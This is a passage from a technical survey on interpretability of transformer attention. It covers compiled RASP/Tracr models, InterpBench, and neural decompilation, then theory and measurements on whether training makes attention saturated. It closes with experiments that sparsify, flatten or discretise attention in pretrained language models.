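The compressed model of the sorting program was less faithful. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, but the outputs of its individual layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target`, which the compressed model seemed to store as one number instead of a one-hot vector. The source program therefore no longer described the model exactly, even though the training had penalised such differences. The change also matters for attention, because the one-hot vectors give compiled heads their all-or-nothing scores.

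### Training models to match a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) sought realism in another way, by training 86 new transformers from scratch to follow known algorithms. Of these algorithms, 85 came from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of one that researchers had found in GPT-2.

The method swaps intermediate results between inputs. Suppose the fraction program runs on x a c x a, but we replace `is_x` with the values it would have on a a a a a. The output then becomes 0 at every position. If an MLP in the new model is supposed to compute `is_x`, the same swap in that MLP should also change the model's output to 0. Training penalises the model whenever its output differs from the program's. It also swaps the outputs of heads and MLPs that have no counterpart in the program, and penalises any change in the result. Without this second penalty,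 components outside the intended algorithm influenced the output.

The 16 main models passed both kinds of swap test on all validation inputs. For the fraction task, the distribution of weights in one MLP was also much closer to that of an ordinarily trained model than Tracr's was. But when Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of supposedly irrelevant components to zero instead of swapping them, the models' answers changed. They say this may mean that the intended algorithms don't fully describe the models, but also that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

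All these tests measure the outputs of heads and MLPs, and the training objective doesn't include attention weights. A head could therefore pass by producing the right output from a soft mixture of positions. Since a model can match a program component by component without saturated attention, these models aren't evidence that realistic training leads to discrete attention.

Transformers built from RASP programs are still useful for calibrating other methods. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP-based transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. To test a measure of whether two models share an algorithm, they trained 100 variants of each transformer using the method of Gupta and colleagues. The measure compares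 the models' internal representations and requires no description of the algorithm. It was high for variants of the same program, and it averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

### Learning to decompile

A compiler can also generate data for training a model to reverse it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to predict each program from the compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, the model reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. Many of the differences were harmless, such as taking the absolute value of a number that could never be negative.

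The test was easier than it may appear. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% computed the same function as another program in the dataset, so many of the test functions had probably appeared in the decompiler's training data, though usually in different code. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiled. Compiled weight matrices also encode the source program almost directly, since a query-key matrix is a table of the selector's condition. Decompiling an ordinarily trained model, which has no source program to recover, requires other methods.

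### Why success does not transfer

A tool can succeed on Tracr models by exploiting regularities that the compiler introduced, such as separate dimensions for each variable and scores with only a few possible values. This is the main difficulty for path analysis, because sharp attention would have to be established in a trained model, whereas the compiler guarantees it by multiplying every score by 100.

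RASP programs also do a narrower range of things than language models do. Each compiled model runs one algorithm with a definite answer, while a language model outputs probabilities, and many of its components only make some next tokens slightly more or less likely. As Lindner and colleagues point out, RASP can't express this kind of computation, and its selectors can't represent graded attention.

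Failure on a compiled model is more informative than success. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also handle Tracr's simpler ones, so compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because a good method might depend on features that only trained models have.

The more realistic models of Gupta and colleagues can mislead in a similar way. On these models, a method that finds important components by swapping activations clearly outperformed one that uses gradients, although an earlier comparison that included Tracr models had found them about equally good. The gradients in the new models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap test succeeded. The gradient-based method may therefore have done badly because of how the researchers made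 the models, and might do better on ordinary ones.

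## Whether training drives attention towards saturation

Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100. Training an ordinary model could have a similar effect, because the scores grow as the query and key weights grow. Two lines of theory predict that gradient descent keeps enlarging these weights and so drives softmax towards a discrete choice. Engineers who train large models also see scores grow, but they treat the growth as a fault and limit it.

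### Weights that grow without bound

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, define saturation for a whole network. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on the input $x$. The saturated network is the limit as a common factor $c$ on all the weights grows:

$$sf(x;\theta) = \lim_{c \to \infty} f(x; c\,\theta)$$

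Like a falling temperature, a growing $c$ turns softmax attention into saturated attention.

The argument that training leads to saturation assumes that all weights grow without bound and at the same rate. Late in training, the weights are then close to a fixed vector $\theta'$ times a growing number $c(t)$, where $t$ counts training steps. Letting $t$ go to infinity has the same effect as letting $c$ go to infinity, so the network converges to the saturated version of $\theta'$.

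If scores tie in the limit, "at the same rate" has to be read strictly. Suppose two weights serve directly as the scores of two positions, and equal $t+1$ and $t$ after $t$ steps. Their ratio approaches 1, so the positions tie in the saturated network and each gets half the attention. But softmax depends on the difference between the scores, which is always 1, so the positions get 0.73 and 0.27 of the attention at every step.

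To test whether weights grow during training, Merrill and colleagues examined 104 checkpoints (saved copies) of T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters. The norm of the weights, meaning the length of the vector containing them all, grew almost exactly in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. The norms of later layers grew faster than those of earlier ones, but each followed the same curve.

A simple model of training explains the square root. If each step is perpendicular to the current weight vector and has length $s$, Pythagoras's theorem gives

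$$\|\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = \|\theta_t\|^2 + s^2$$

so after $t$ steps the norm is about $s\sqrt{t}$. In T5, the cosine similarity between the steps and the weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly 0, the value for perpendicular vectors, which fits this model. Steps that pointed along the weights would have allowed much faster growth.

The same model casts doubt on the assumption that the direction of the weights settles down. Merrill and colleagues observed that the cosine similarity between successive T5 checkpoints quickly approached 1, but random steps would produce this too. The weights after $t$ random steps and after $t+m$ steps have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{t/(t+m)}$, which is 0.995 for the last two of 104 evenly spaced checkpoints. Yet the similarity between steps $t$ and $2t$ would be only 0.71 however large $t$ was, so the direction would never converge.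 T5's steps were not random, but comparing neighbouring checkpoints can't distinguish a direction that converges from one that keeps changing in this way.

### How close trained models came to their saturated versions

Merrill and colleagues then compared the internal vectors of trained models with those of copies whose weights they had multiplied by 1,000. They ran the base versions of T5, XLNet, RoBERTa and BERT on 100 sentences and computed the cosine similarity at each layer. In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet. For RoBERTa it was 0.94 in the second-to-last layer and 0.65 in the last. BERT had lower similarity than the other models. Randomly initialized models had a similarity of about zero, except for T5, and training raised it in every case. Merrill and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa scored higher than BERT, which has nearly the same architecture, because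 it trained for longer.

They also trained language models with 38 million parameters on two small collections of text, and these models reached a similarity of 1.00. In the enlarged copies of the models trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, most heads attended to either about one position or about 41, which is roughly the average number visible in a text of 83 positions under a causal mask. The first group resembles the hard heads from the theory of saturated attention, and the second resembles the uniform heads. In the better of the two architectures, a few heads lay in between.

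A head that still averages after such an enlargement must have had almost exactly equal scores beforehand. A path analysis of these small models would therefore need to split only on the other heads.

The evidence for discrete attention is much weaker in the larger models. A similarity of 0.9 means an angle of 26 degrees between the two vectors, and 0.65 means almost 50. More importantly, heads can select different positions even when the vectors are similar. Each head only adds to the residual stream, so it can copy from the wrong position without changing the total much. Suppose the stream holds a vector of length 1 and a head adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.2. If the head in the enlarged model adds a different vector of the same length, perpendicular to both, the totals still have a similarity of 1/1.04, or 0.96. A low similarity might also come from the MLPs or the bias terms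 rather than from attention, because the factor of 1,000 applies to them as well.

Reaching the enlarged copy would also take far more training. If the norm grows as $\sqrt{t}$, multiplying it by 1,000 takes a million times as many training steps. The models are also old. None of the four pretrained ones is an ordinary left-to-right decoder like those behind current chatbots, and the 38-million-parameter models, which do predict text from left to right, are tiny by present standards. These measurements are therefore evidence that training can move a network towards its saturated version, but they don't establish how discrete the attention of a current model is.

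### Why descent separates one token from the rest

A different theory describes the direction that a single attention head's weights take as they grow. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, study a model that reads a sequence of tokens and gives a yes-or-no answer. Training adjusts the model's one query vector $p$. Each token has a key $k_t$, and the head averages the tokens using softmax weights. A fixed linear readout $v$ turns this average into a number whose sign is the answer.

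A token is useful to the extent that the readout, applied to that token alone, favours the correct answer. The head's output is a weighted average, so it can never be more useful than the best token in the sequence. Training lowers the loss by moving weight towards that token, and as long as any weight remains elsewhere, sharper attention lowers the loss further. No finite query $p$ is therefore optimal, and its length keeps growing.

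Many directions would favour the same token. Under the right conditions, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest query that puts the chosen token $\alpha_i$ ahead by a score gap of at least 1 in every training input $i$:

$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot (k_{i\alpha_i} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } t \ne \alpha_i$$

A support vector machine, which is a type of classifier, solves the same kind of problem to separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Here the margin is between the chosen tokens and the rest.

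In one of the paper's examples, the best token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the other two have the keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The shortest query that satisfies the constraints is about (−0.10, 0.99), which gives the best token a score of 1 and the others 0 and −0.10. Longer queries in the same direction give these attention weights:

| Length relative to the shortest query | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
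| Weight on the best token | 58.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 99.99% |

The head saturates on a token if that token's weight tends to 1 as the query vector's norm grows and its direction stays fixed. This happens whenever the token scores strictly higher than every other token. At any finite norm the other weights are still positive, so training never fully saturates the head.

Sharpening also slows down over time, because the gradient is roughly proportional to the leakage, which is small in a sharp head. With a constant step size, the gap grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the leakage shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Reaching 0.1% leakage therefore takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 1%.

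*Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) proves that the norm grows at least logarithmically for a family of methods that includes gradient descent. It also proves that, under gradient descent, the squared distance from the final direction shrinks at least as fast as $(\ln \ln k)^2/\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of steps. Leaving out the constant factor, this is 0.50 after a million steps and 0.40 after a trillion. Convergence may be faster than the bound, and earlier work proved a much better rate for tokens that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

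### How far the max-margin result reaches

The theorems make strong assumptions, including a single head in a single layer, a fixed readout, small training steps, and no penalty on large weights. There must also be a query that separates the right token from the others in every training input. One almost always exists if the vectors have at least as many entries as there are training inputs, and at least as many as the number of tokens per input minus one. A language model has vectors with thousands of entries but trains on trillions of tokens, so nothing guarantees that one set of weights can separate the right token in every context.

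Convergence also depends on the initial weights. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove convergence from any start only for a single training input in which all tokens except the best one are equally useful. In general, the weights must already be large and point close to a solution. That solution may select a token that is more useful than its closest competitors but not the most useful in the input, so a head can end up attending almost entirely to the wrong token. When the readout is trained too, their proof covers only the best weights within a size limit that is gradually loosened, not gradient descent itself.

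The linear readout also makes it optimal to attend to a single token, since an average of token scores can't exceed the highest score. In a real transformer, an MLP and further layers follow the head, and they sometimes need an average, for instance to compute majority. The paper extends part of its analysis to non-linear readouts, but again only for optimal weights under a size limit.

To check the theory on a real model, Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer on small photographs for 400 epochs (passes through the data). They measured the sparsity of its attention by the effective number of positions, which is one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. For the weights 0.757, 0.102, 0.102 and 0.038 from the first softmax example, it equals 1.68. The number fell as the query-key weights of the last layer grew, as the theory predicts. But they computed it from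 the average attention over 12 heads, which would look spread out even if each head picked a single, different patch. The result therefore doesn't show how sharp the individual heads were.

Later work shows that the optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, affects which margin grows. Julistiono and colleagues find that different versions of their method converge to different directions on the same data. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix equally strong in all the directions it affects. In a simplified model that predicts the next token, Muon widens the score gaps and concentrates attention on the correct token in each training context. The order of the scores carries over to new texts, because a query that scores one token above another does so in any context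 that contains both.

### Weight decay

Both theories leave out weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Adding it to the simple model of perpendicular steps puts a ceiling on the norm. If each step removes a fraction $r$ of the weights and adds a perpendicular piece of length $s$, growth stops when the two effects balance:

$$2r\|\theta\|^2 \approx s^2, \qquad \|\theta\| \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{2r}}$$

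The norm approaches this ceiling over roughly $1/(2r)$ steps. In AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, $r$ is the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001, growth levels off after about 50,000 steps if the decay setting is 0.01, and after about 5,000 steps if it is 0.1, a common choice for large models. Attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so this tenfold increase in decay lowers the ceiling on the scores about tenfold.

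Merrill and colleagues tested weight decay on small models and found that large values kept the parameter norm from growing, while the usual value of 0.01 probably did not. Each run lasted one pass through a small dataset, so it may have been too short to reach a ceiling like this one.

### Query-key normalisation, capping and clipping

Weight decay acts on all weights alike, but other methods act specifically on the attention scores, or logits, because very high scores often accompany sudden jumps in the loss. *MERIT* (2025) reports that when GPT models are trained with AdamW on very large batches, the highest score surges, attention collapses to a single position, and the model generalises worse. The state that the theories predict therefore appears in this literature as a form of training failure.

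Growth in the weights seems to be the cause. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) separates the effect of the queries' and keys' length from that of the angle between them, and attributes the rising maximum scores to length.

**Query-key normalisation** rescales each query and key to a standard length, $\sqrt{d}$ for a head of dimension $d$, before taking their product. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, no score can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 11.3 when $d = 128$. If the best key matches the query perfectly and the others are perpendicular to it, the gap is also 11.3, and about 1.2% of the attention leaks to the other keys over 1,000 positions. Such a head can be nearly hard, but it can't get any sharper unless the learned scaling factors that usually follow the normalisation grow.

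Normalising the queries and keys changes the norm-growth argument. Larger norms in the query and key matrices would otherwise increase the attention scores, but normalisation cancels this effect, so only the few scaling factors can still sharpen attention.

The method depends on normalising each head separately. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes persistent score growth in a model that normalised the queries and keys of all heads in a layer together, and reports that normalising per head suppressed it. Joint normalisation controls only the total length across heads, so a few heads can account for most of it. With 32 heads of dimension 128, a single head that accounted for all of it could reach a score of 362, compared with 11.3 under per-head normalisation.

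**Soft-capping** replaces each score $s$ with $\tau \tanh(s/\tau)$, which never exceeds the cap $\tau$. This preserves the order of the scores but can greatly shrink the gaps between them. With a cap of 50, scores of 120 and 100 become 49.2 and 48.2. If these are the only two positions, the original gap of 20 makes the head almost perfectly hard, but the capped gap of about 1 gives the lower-scoring position 27% of the weight.

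**Clipping** changes the model's weights instead of the scores. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) introduced QK-Clip for a language model with 1.04 trillion parameters. After each training step, if a head's highest score $S$ was above a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key matrices by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$ each, which multiplies all the head's scores by $\tau/S$. This is equivalent to raising the head's temperature. The model's own type of attention needs a small variation of the method. If a head's highest score is 250 and the threshold is 100, a score gap of 20 shrinks to 8, and the head's leakage over 1,000 positions could rise from almost nothing to 25%.

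The Kimi Team rejected the other two methods for this model. Soft-capping does not stop the underlying products from growing, and query-key normalisation needs complete keys, which the model's compressed form of attention never computes when generating text.

In Kimi K2, clipping with a threshold of 100 affected 12.7% of the heads at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head's highest score fell below 100 and clipping had no further effect. This is hard to reconcile with scores that keep growing throughout training, although Kimi K2 also used weight decay, which the theories exclude. In a smaller test with 3 billion parameters, clipping with a threshold of 30 barely changed the loss.

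*Motif 3* (2026) also combines Muon with per-head clipping. However, *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) reports that clipping at 30 or 100 did not prevent instability at the highest learning rates, whereas either query-key normalisation or lower learning rates for the query and key weights seemed sufficient to control the maximum scores.

### What the highest scores reveal

Several technical reports from 2025 and 2026 give the highest attention scores that their developers observed:

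| Model | Control on scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Team's 53-billion-parameter test model | None | Above 1,000 |
| Kimi K2 | Clipping at 100 | 100, later lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | About 4,800 |
| Image-processing part of a driving model | Query-key normalisation | 5,125 |
| The same | Clipping at 1,000 | 995 |

The Qwen figure is from *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), and the last two are from *DriveZero* (2026). The driving model shows that normalisation doesn't always keep scores low.

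These numbers are far above the score gap of 18.4 that keeps leakage to 1% over a million positions. Even Kimi K2's threshold of 100 would easily allow nearly hard attention. But a high score doesn't imply a large gap, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Scores of 4,800 and 4,799 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, just like scores of 1 and 0.

A maximum over all heads also describes only the most extreme ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 26 to 28 of the 784 heads exceeded a score of 100. *MUON-RT* identifies them as attention sinks, heads that put most of their weight on a fixed position such as the first token, and traces their high scores to constant terms in the queries and keys. If such a head selects the same position on every input, it is nearly hard but adds no branches. For typical heads, the spread between the highest and lowest scores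 is more informative. The average spread of 5.69 in Gemma 2B is too small for near-saturation on a long text.

The scores in Qwen also didn't keep rising during fine-tuning. With any of three optimisers, the overall maximum stayed within 1% of its original value, and the largest scores of individual heads grew by at most 13–20%. Fine-tuning is brief compared with the original training, so this doesn't rule out slow growth.

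The reason for limiting scores seems to be computer arithmetic more than sharp attention itself. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) found that scores grew larger when models trained on longer sequences, but that this destabilised training mainly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Runs in 32-bit arithmetic stayed stable in settings where the 16-bit runs failed. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) studied such failures in low precision and found that clipping the query and key weights rescued both test runs, while a numerical adjustment inside the softmax rescued neither.

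Rounding also matters for path analysis. Between 4,096 and 8,192, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 32 apart, so storing attention scores of this size in bfloat16 could turn a gap of 10 between two positions into a tie or a gap of 32. Computers often store the scores in a more precise format, but they compute them from rounded queries and keys, so large scores still have large errors. A path condition for a head with scores this large would need a margin that covers the rounding error, even if the head is nearly hard in exact arithmetic.

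Newer architectures also have fewer layers in which attention can saturate. Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, uses a softmax-based form of attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The other 69 update a running memory as they read and have no softmax over positions. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, the 24 layers use sparse attention, which first selects a subset of positions and gives all others an attention weight of exactly zero. Part of the discreteness in those layers therefore comes from the design, regardless of how large the model's weights grow.

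## What happens when attention in pretrained language models is made sparser or harder

We can test how discrete a trained model's attention is by changing it, for instance by removing all but the highest-scoring positions, and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. This is a more direct test than looking for very high attention scores, because a few such scores are weak evidence about the whole model. Researchers have run these experiments mostly to make models faster, but the results are also evidence about whether saturated attention describes the models well.

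### Four meanings of "sharp attention"

Papers call attention "sharp" or "sparse" on the basis of at least four different findings:

- The attention weights have low entropy. The entropy of a row is $-\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, which is zero if one position has all the weight and $\ln n$ if $n$ positions share it equally.
- A small set of positions holds most of the weight, say 90%.
- The model's predictions barely change when the positions outside a small set get zero weight.
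- The predictions barely change when all the positions in that set get the same weight.

Treating a head as saturated means removing the low-weight positions and giving the rest equal weight, so it is only justified if the model still works after both changes. One change can easily be harmless when the other is not. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, −1 and 0. The head outputs 0.3. Removing the last position and rescaling the other weights gives 0.33, which is close. Making the two remaining weights equal gives 0, because the values cancel.

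Low entropy and concentration are easier to measure, but they only bound the error from removing positions. That error is at most the combined attention weight of the removed positions times the largest difference between two value vectors. It is negligible if the removed weight is one millionth, but at 10% it could exceed the whole output of a head that averages many values.

### Entropy and concentration in trained models

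Some heads appear to be almost perfectly hard. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found two groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. "Rigid" heads have an attention entropy below $10^{-5}$ throughout the input. At that entropy, all positions other than the top one share less than one millionth of the weight, so the top score must exceed every other score by at least 14. The entropy of "dynamic" heads rises and falls from one query position to the next.

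The same head can be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so nobody can list the hard heads in advance. This matters less for a path analysis that starts from a recorded run, because the analyst can check each head on that run.

However, the comparison between texts relies on an approximation. To save computation, Xu and colleagues split each text into segments and represented the queries in a segment by two artificial vectors, one with the highest value of each entry and one with the lowest. They did the same for the keys. These vectors can produce larger scores than any real query and key, and larger scores make softmax sharper. Fewer heads may therefore be rigid at the level of single tokens.

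Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how concentrated attention is in Qwen2.5-1.5B, on texts of 2,048 tokens:

| Weight of a position | Share of all positions | Share of all attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1 | 0.15% | 53.8% |
| At least 0.01 | 0.99% | 76.9% |
| At least 0.001 | 6.3% | 92.5% |
| Below 0.0001 | 75.1% | 1.2% |

The average attention row has about 1,000 positions. One or two of them have a weight of 0.1 or more, and together these hold just over half the weight. It takes dozens of positions to cover 90% of the weight. These are averages over all heads, so they can't show whether each head is moderately concentrated or whether some heads are hard and others nearly uniform. Such a mixture would fit the theory of saturated attention well.

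Sharpness is also a poor predictor of how well a model finds information. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with fewer, wider attention heads while keeping the number of attention parameters the same (*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*). In models with 0.6 billion parameters, widening the heads from 128 to 512 entries raised the average score on a long-text retrieval benchmark from 31 to 41 out of 100. Neither the entropy of the attention nor changes in the ranking of tokens fully explained the improvement.

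### Attention sinks

A nearly one-hot head may be selecting nothing useful. In many language models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a large share of attention goes to a sink token, usually the first token, which is often just a start-of-text marker. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), previous work explains sinks as an outlet for surplus attention. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes attention to a sink as an approximate no-op, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

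This works because sinks tend to have small value vectors. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends identifying them by the combination of a high attention weight and a short value vector. This combination can mislead a path analysis, because the token with the most weight may contribute little to the output. Suppose a head gives the first token 95% of its weight and one other token 5%, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 10. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.095 to the output, and the other contributes one of length 0.5. A hard head would keep only the first token, discarding most of the original head's effect.

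Sinks can also dominate averages over heads. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which the first token received 47% of the attention. Adding a learned gate, which can scale down a head's output, reduced this to under 5%. In a model like the ungated one, sharpness averaged over all heads would partly measure how often they attend to the sink.

A head that attends to the first token only on some inputs would act like an if-statement, either fetching information or doing nothing. Some evidence suggests that heads switch in this way. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* uses the weight on the first token to estimate how active a head is at each query position. It likens attention heads to a mixture of experts, a design in which only some subnetworks process each token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 paper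 by Guo and colleagues on "active-dormant" heads. Xu and colleagues found heads that were rigid on one text and dynamic on another, which would fit this description, but they did not establish that the rigid heads attend to sinks.

A check for switching can't be limited to the first token, because attention sinks can also form later in the sequence. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model worked on competition mathematics problems, additional sinks formed in its middle layers, for example at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. The vectors at these positions were at least ten times as long as those of an average token. Not all models have these additional sinks.

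Removing sinks from a trained model is risky. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* notes that many sink heads seem redundant, yet deleting the first token can substantially damage a model that relies on it. Another option is to build the model differently. In 2023, Miller proposed adding a constant to the denominator of softmax so that all of a head's weights can approach zero together. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned parameter that serves as a sink, but its first token can still receive a lot of attention.

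### Removing positions without retraining

In the most detailed of these studies, Zhu and colleagues tested removal directly. They froze all the learned weights in ten pretrained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced only the step that turns attention scores into attention weights, usually in every head and layer at once. They used perplexity to measure how well the models predicted about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

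In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they kept a fixed fraction of the highest-scoring positions in each row and set the other weights to zero. The second column here is calculated from an average row of about 1,000 positions:

| Positions kept | Average number kept | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 0.131% |
| 25% | 256 | 0.828% |
| 15% | 154 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 102 | 7.8% |
| 6.5% | 67 | 15.2% |
| 2.6% | 27 | 37.9% |
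| 1% | 11 | 90.5% |
| 0.65% | 7 | 144.7% |

Dropping half of the positions barely changes the loss, and keeping only a quarter raises it slightly. With fewer than that, the loss climbs steadily and never levels off at a small set of positions. The sweep stops before reaching hard attention, which would keep one position per row, but the trend suggests that making every head in this model hard at once would ruin its predictions. The experiment never changed one head at a time, so individual heads might still tolerate hard attention.

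A small average loss can also occur alongside larger failures. Keeping only the positions that score above the row's average, about half of them, raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.31%. Zhu and colleagues applied the same rule to two larger models and tested them on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity rose by 6.7% for Qwen2.5-72B and 11.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by 4.2 percentage points.

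Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration*, obtained a more favourable result with longer texts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Phi 3.5 Mini 32,768 tokens of Paul Graham's essays and had them generate 1,024 more. They limited attention to the $r$ highest-scoring positions, with $r$ ranging from 4 to the full 32,768. Perplexity rose markedly only at $r = 4$. The next value tested was 16, which is 0.05% of the input, so the threshold could be anywhere between the two.

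By contrast, keeping an average of 11 positions nearly doubled Qwen2.5-1.5B's perplexity. Part of the difference may come from the rule for how many positions to keep. Keeping 1% leaves a single position in a row of 100, whereas keeping 16 leaves the first 16 rows untouched. The tests also differed, because Chen and colleagues measured perplexity during generation rather than over a whole document. It is unclear from their description whether the models read the long input with full attention. If they did, the vectors at earlier positions already contained information from the whole text, and later tokens would have needed few direct lookups.

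### Making the remaining weights equal

Giving the kept positions equal weights did far more damage than removing the others. When Zhu and colleagues kept the highest-weighted half of the positions in each attention row of Qwen2.5-1.5B but gave them all the same weight, perplexity became more than 5,000 times higher. This change affected every layer, so errors in early layers also altered the scores in later ones.

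They therefore ran a controlled version that changed one layer at a time. The chosen layer kept only the positions that scored above the row's average and gave them either softmax weights or equal weights. All other layers ran normally. Because the layers below were unchanged, the two runs used the same scores and positions at the chosen layer and differed there only in the weights.

Equal weights increased the loss at all 28 layers. Changing only the first layer made perplexity about 3,500 times higher, while changing any one of the other 27 raised it by about 2% to 22%. These effects would probably add up to much more across the network.

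The experiment rules out a coarser simplification than saturated attention, in which a head picks the relevant half of the text and then averages over it. It does not directly test saturated attention, because it kept about half of the row rather than only the positions tied for the highest score. Even a hard head that puts all its weight on one position would fail this test, because the procedure would spread that weight over hundreds of positions. A fairer test would keep only the positions whose scores are close to the highest, one head at a time, and compare equal weights with the original ones.

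Another experiment gives evidence about how much the exact weights matter near the top. Zhu and colleagues made attention flatter or sharper by multiplying all the scores by a constant. They chose the constants so that both changes moved the attention weights by the same average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Flattening hurt more than sharpening in seven of the ten models. Sharpening hurt more in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the difference was unclear in Llama-3.1-70B. With changes ten times larger, flattening hurt more in eight models, and the difference was unclear in the other two.

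Most models therefore tolerate a move towards saturation better than a move away from it. But the sharpening was mild. Even the stronger version moved only 5 to 7 percentage points of the attention weight into the positions that held 90% of it. At least in Qwen2.5-1.5B, every change tested, including sharpening, made the predictions worse.

The other experiment rounded the scores in each row to a grid of 21 intervals. One version used intervals of equal width, and the other made the top interval a quarter as wide as the bottom one. The second version reduced the added loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B by 72%, and the estimates for all ten models also showed a reduction. Small differences between the highest scores seem to matter most, and saturated attention discards the size of those differences.

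### Discrete weights that are not equal

The models need graded weights, but these don't have to be precise. With 32 intervals that narrow towards the top, perplexity rose by 0.05% to 0.82% in the ten models. But the weights must still decrease exponentially as the score decreases. When Zhu and colleagues made them proportional to the interval's number instead, perplexity in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose about 4,000-fold.

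A related scheme, Rowmax-PoT, rounds each weight to a power of two relative to the highest one. If position $j$ scores $\Delta_j$ below the top, its weight is proportional to $2^{-d_j}$, where

$$d_j = \min\left(20,\; \left\lfloor \frac{\Delta_j}{\ln 2} + \frac12 \right\rfloor\right)$$

For the scores 3, 1, 1 and 0 from the first example, the differences from the top score are 0, 2, 2 and 3, which give $d$ = 0, 3, 3 and 4. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 : ⅛ : ⅛ : 1/16, or 0.762, 0.095, 0.095 and 0.048 after normalisation. Softmax gives 0.757, 0.102, 0.102 and 0.038. With the values 8, 4, 0 and 0, the output is 6.48, compared with 6.47 for softmax and 8 for hard attention.

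Zhu and colleagues designed the scheme for speed, since current GPUs compute exponentials much more slowly than matrix products. A refined version with two levels per factor of two made one attention routine 12% faster on inputs of 8,000 tokens. Rowmax-PoT could also be useful for path analysis, because once all the $d_j$ in a row are fixed, the weights are constants and the head's output is an affine function of the value vectors, as under hard or saturated attention. The path condition is again a set of quadratic inequalities, which require each score difference to lie in a band of width $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

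Rowmax-PoT raised perplexity by less than 1% in nine of the ten models and by 1.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. So a pretrained model can run on exactly discrete attention without retraining, and with little average increase in perplexity, as long as the discrete weights are graded. However, Rowmax-PoT allows many more paths. A row of four positions has 4 outcomes under hard attention and 15 under saturated attention, but up to 34,481 under Rowmax-PoT.

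The modified model also behaves differently from the original. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity rose by only 0.35%, but the most likely next token changed in about 8% of cases. A proof about the modified model might therefore not hold for the original, although a developer could deploy the modified model instead.

### Retraining for sparse attention

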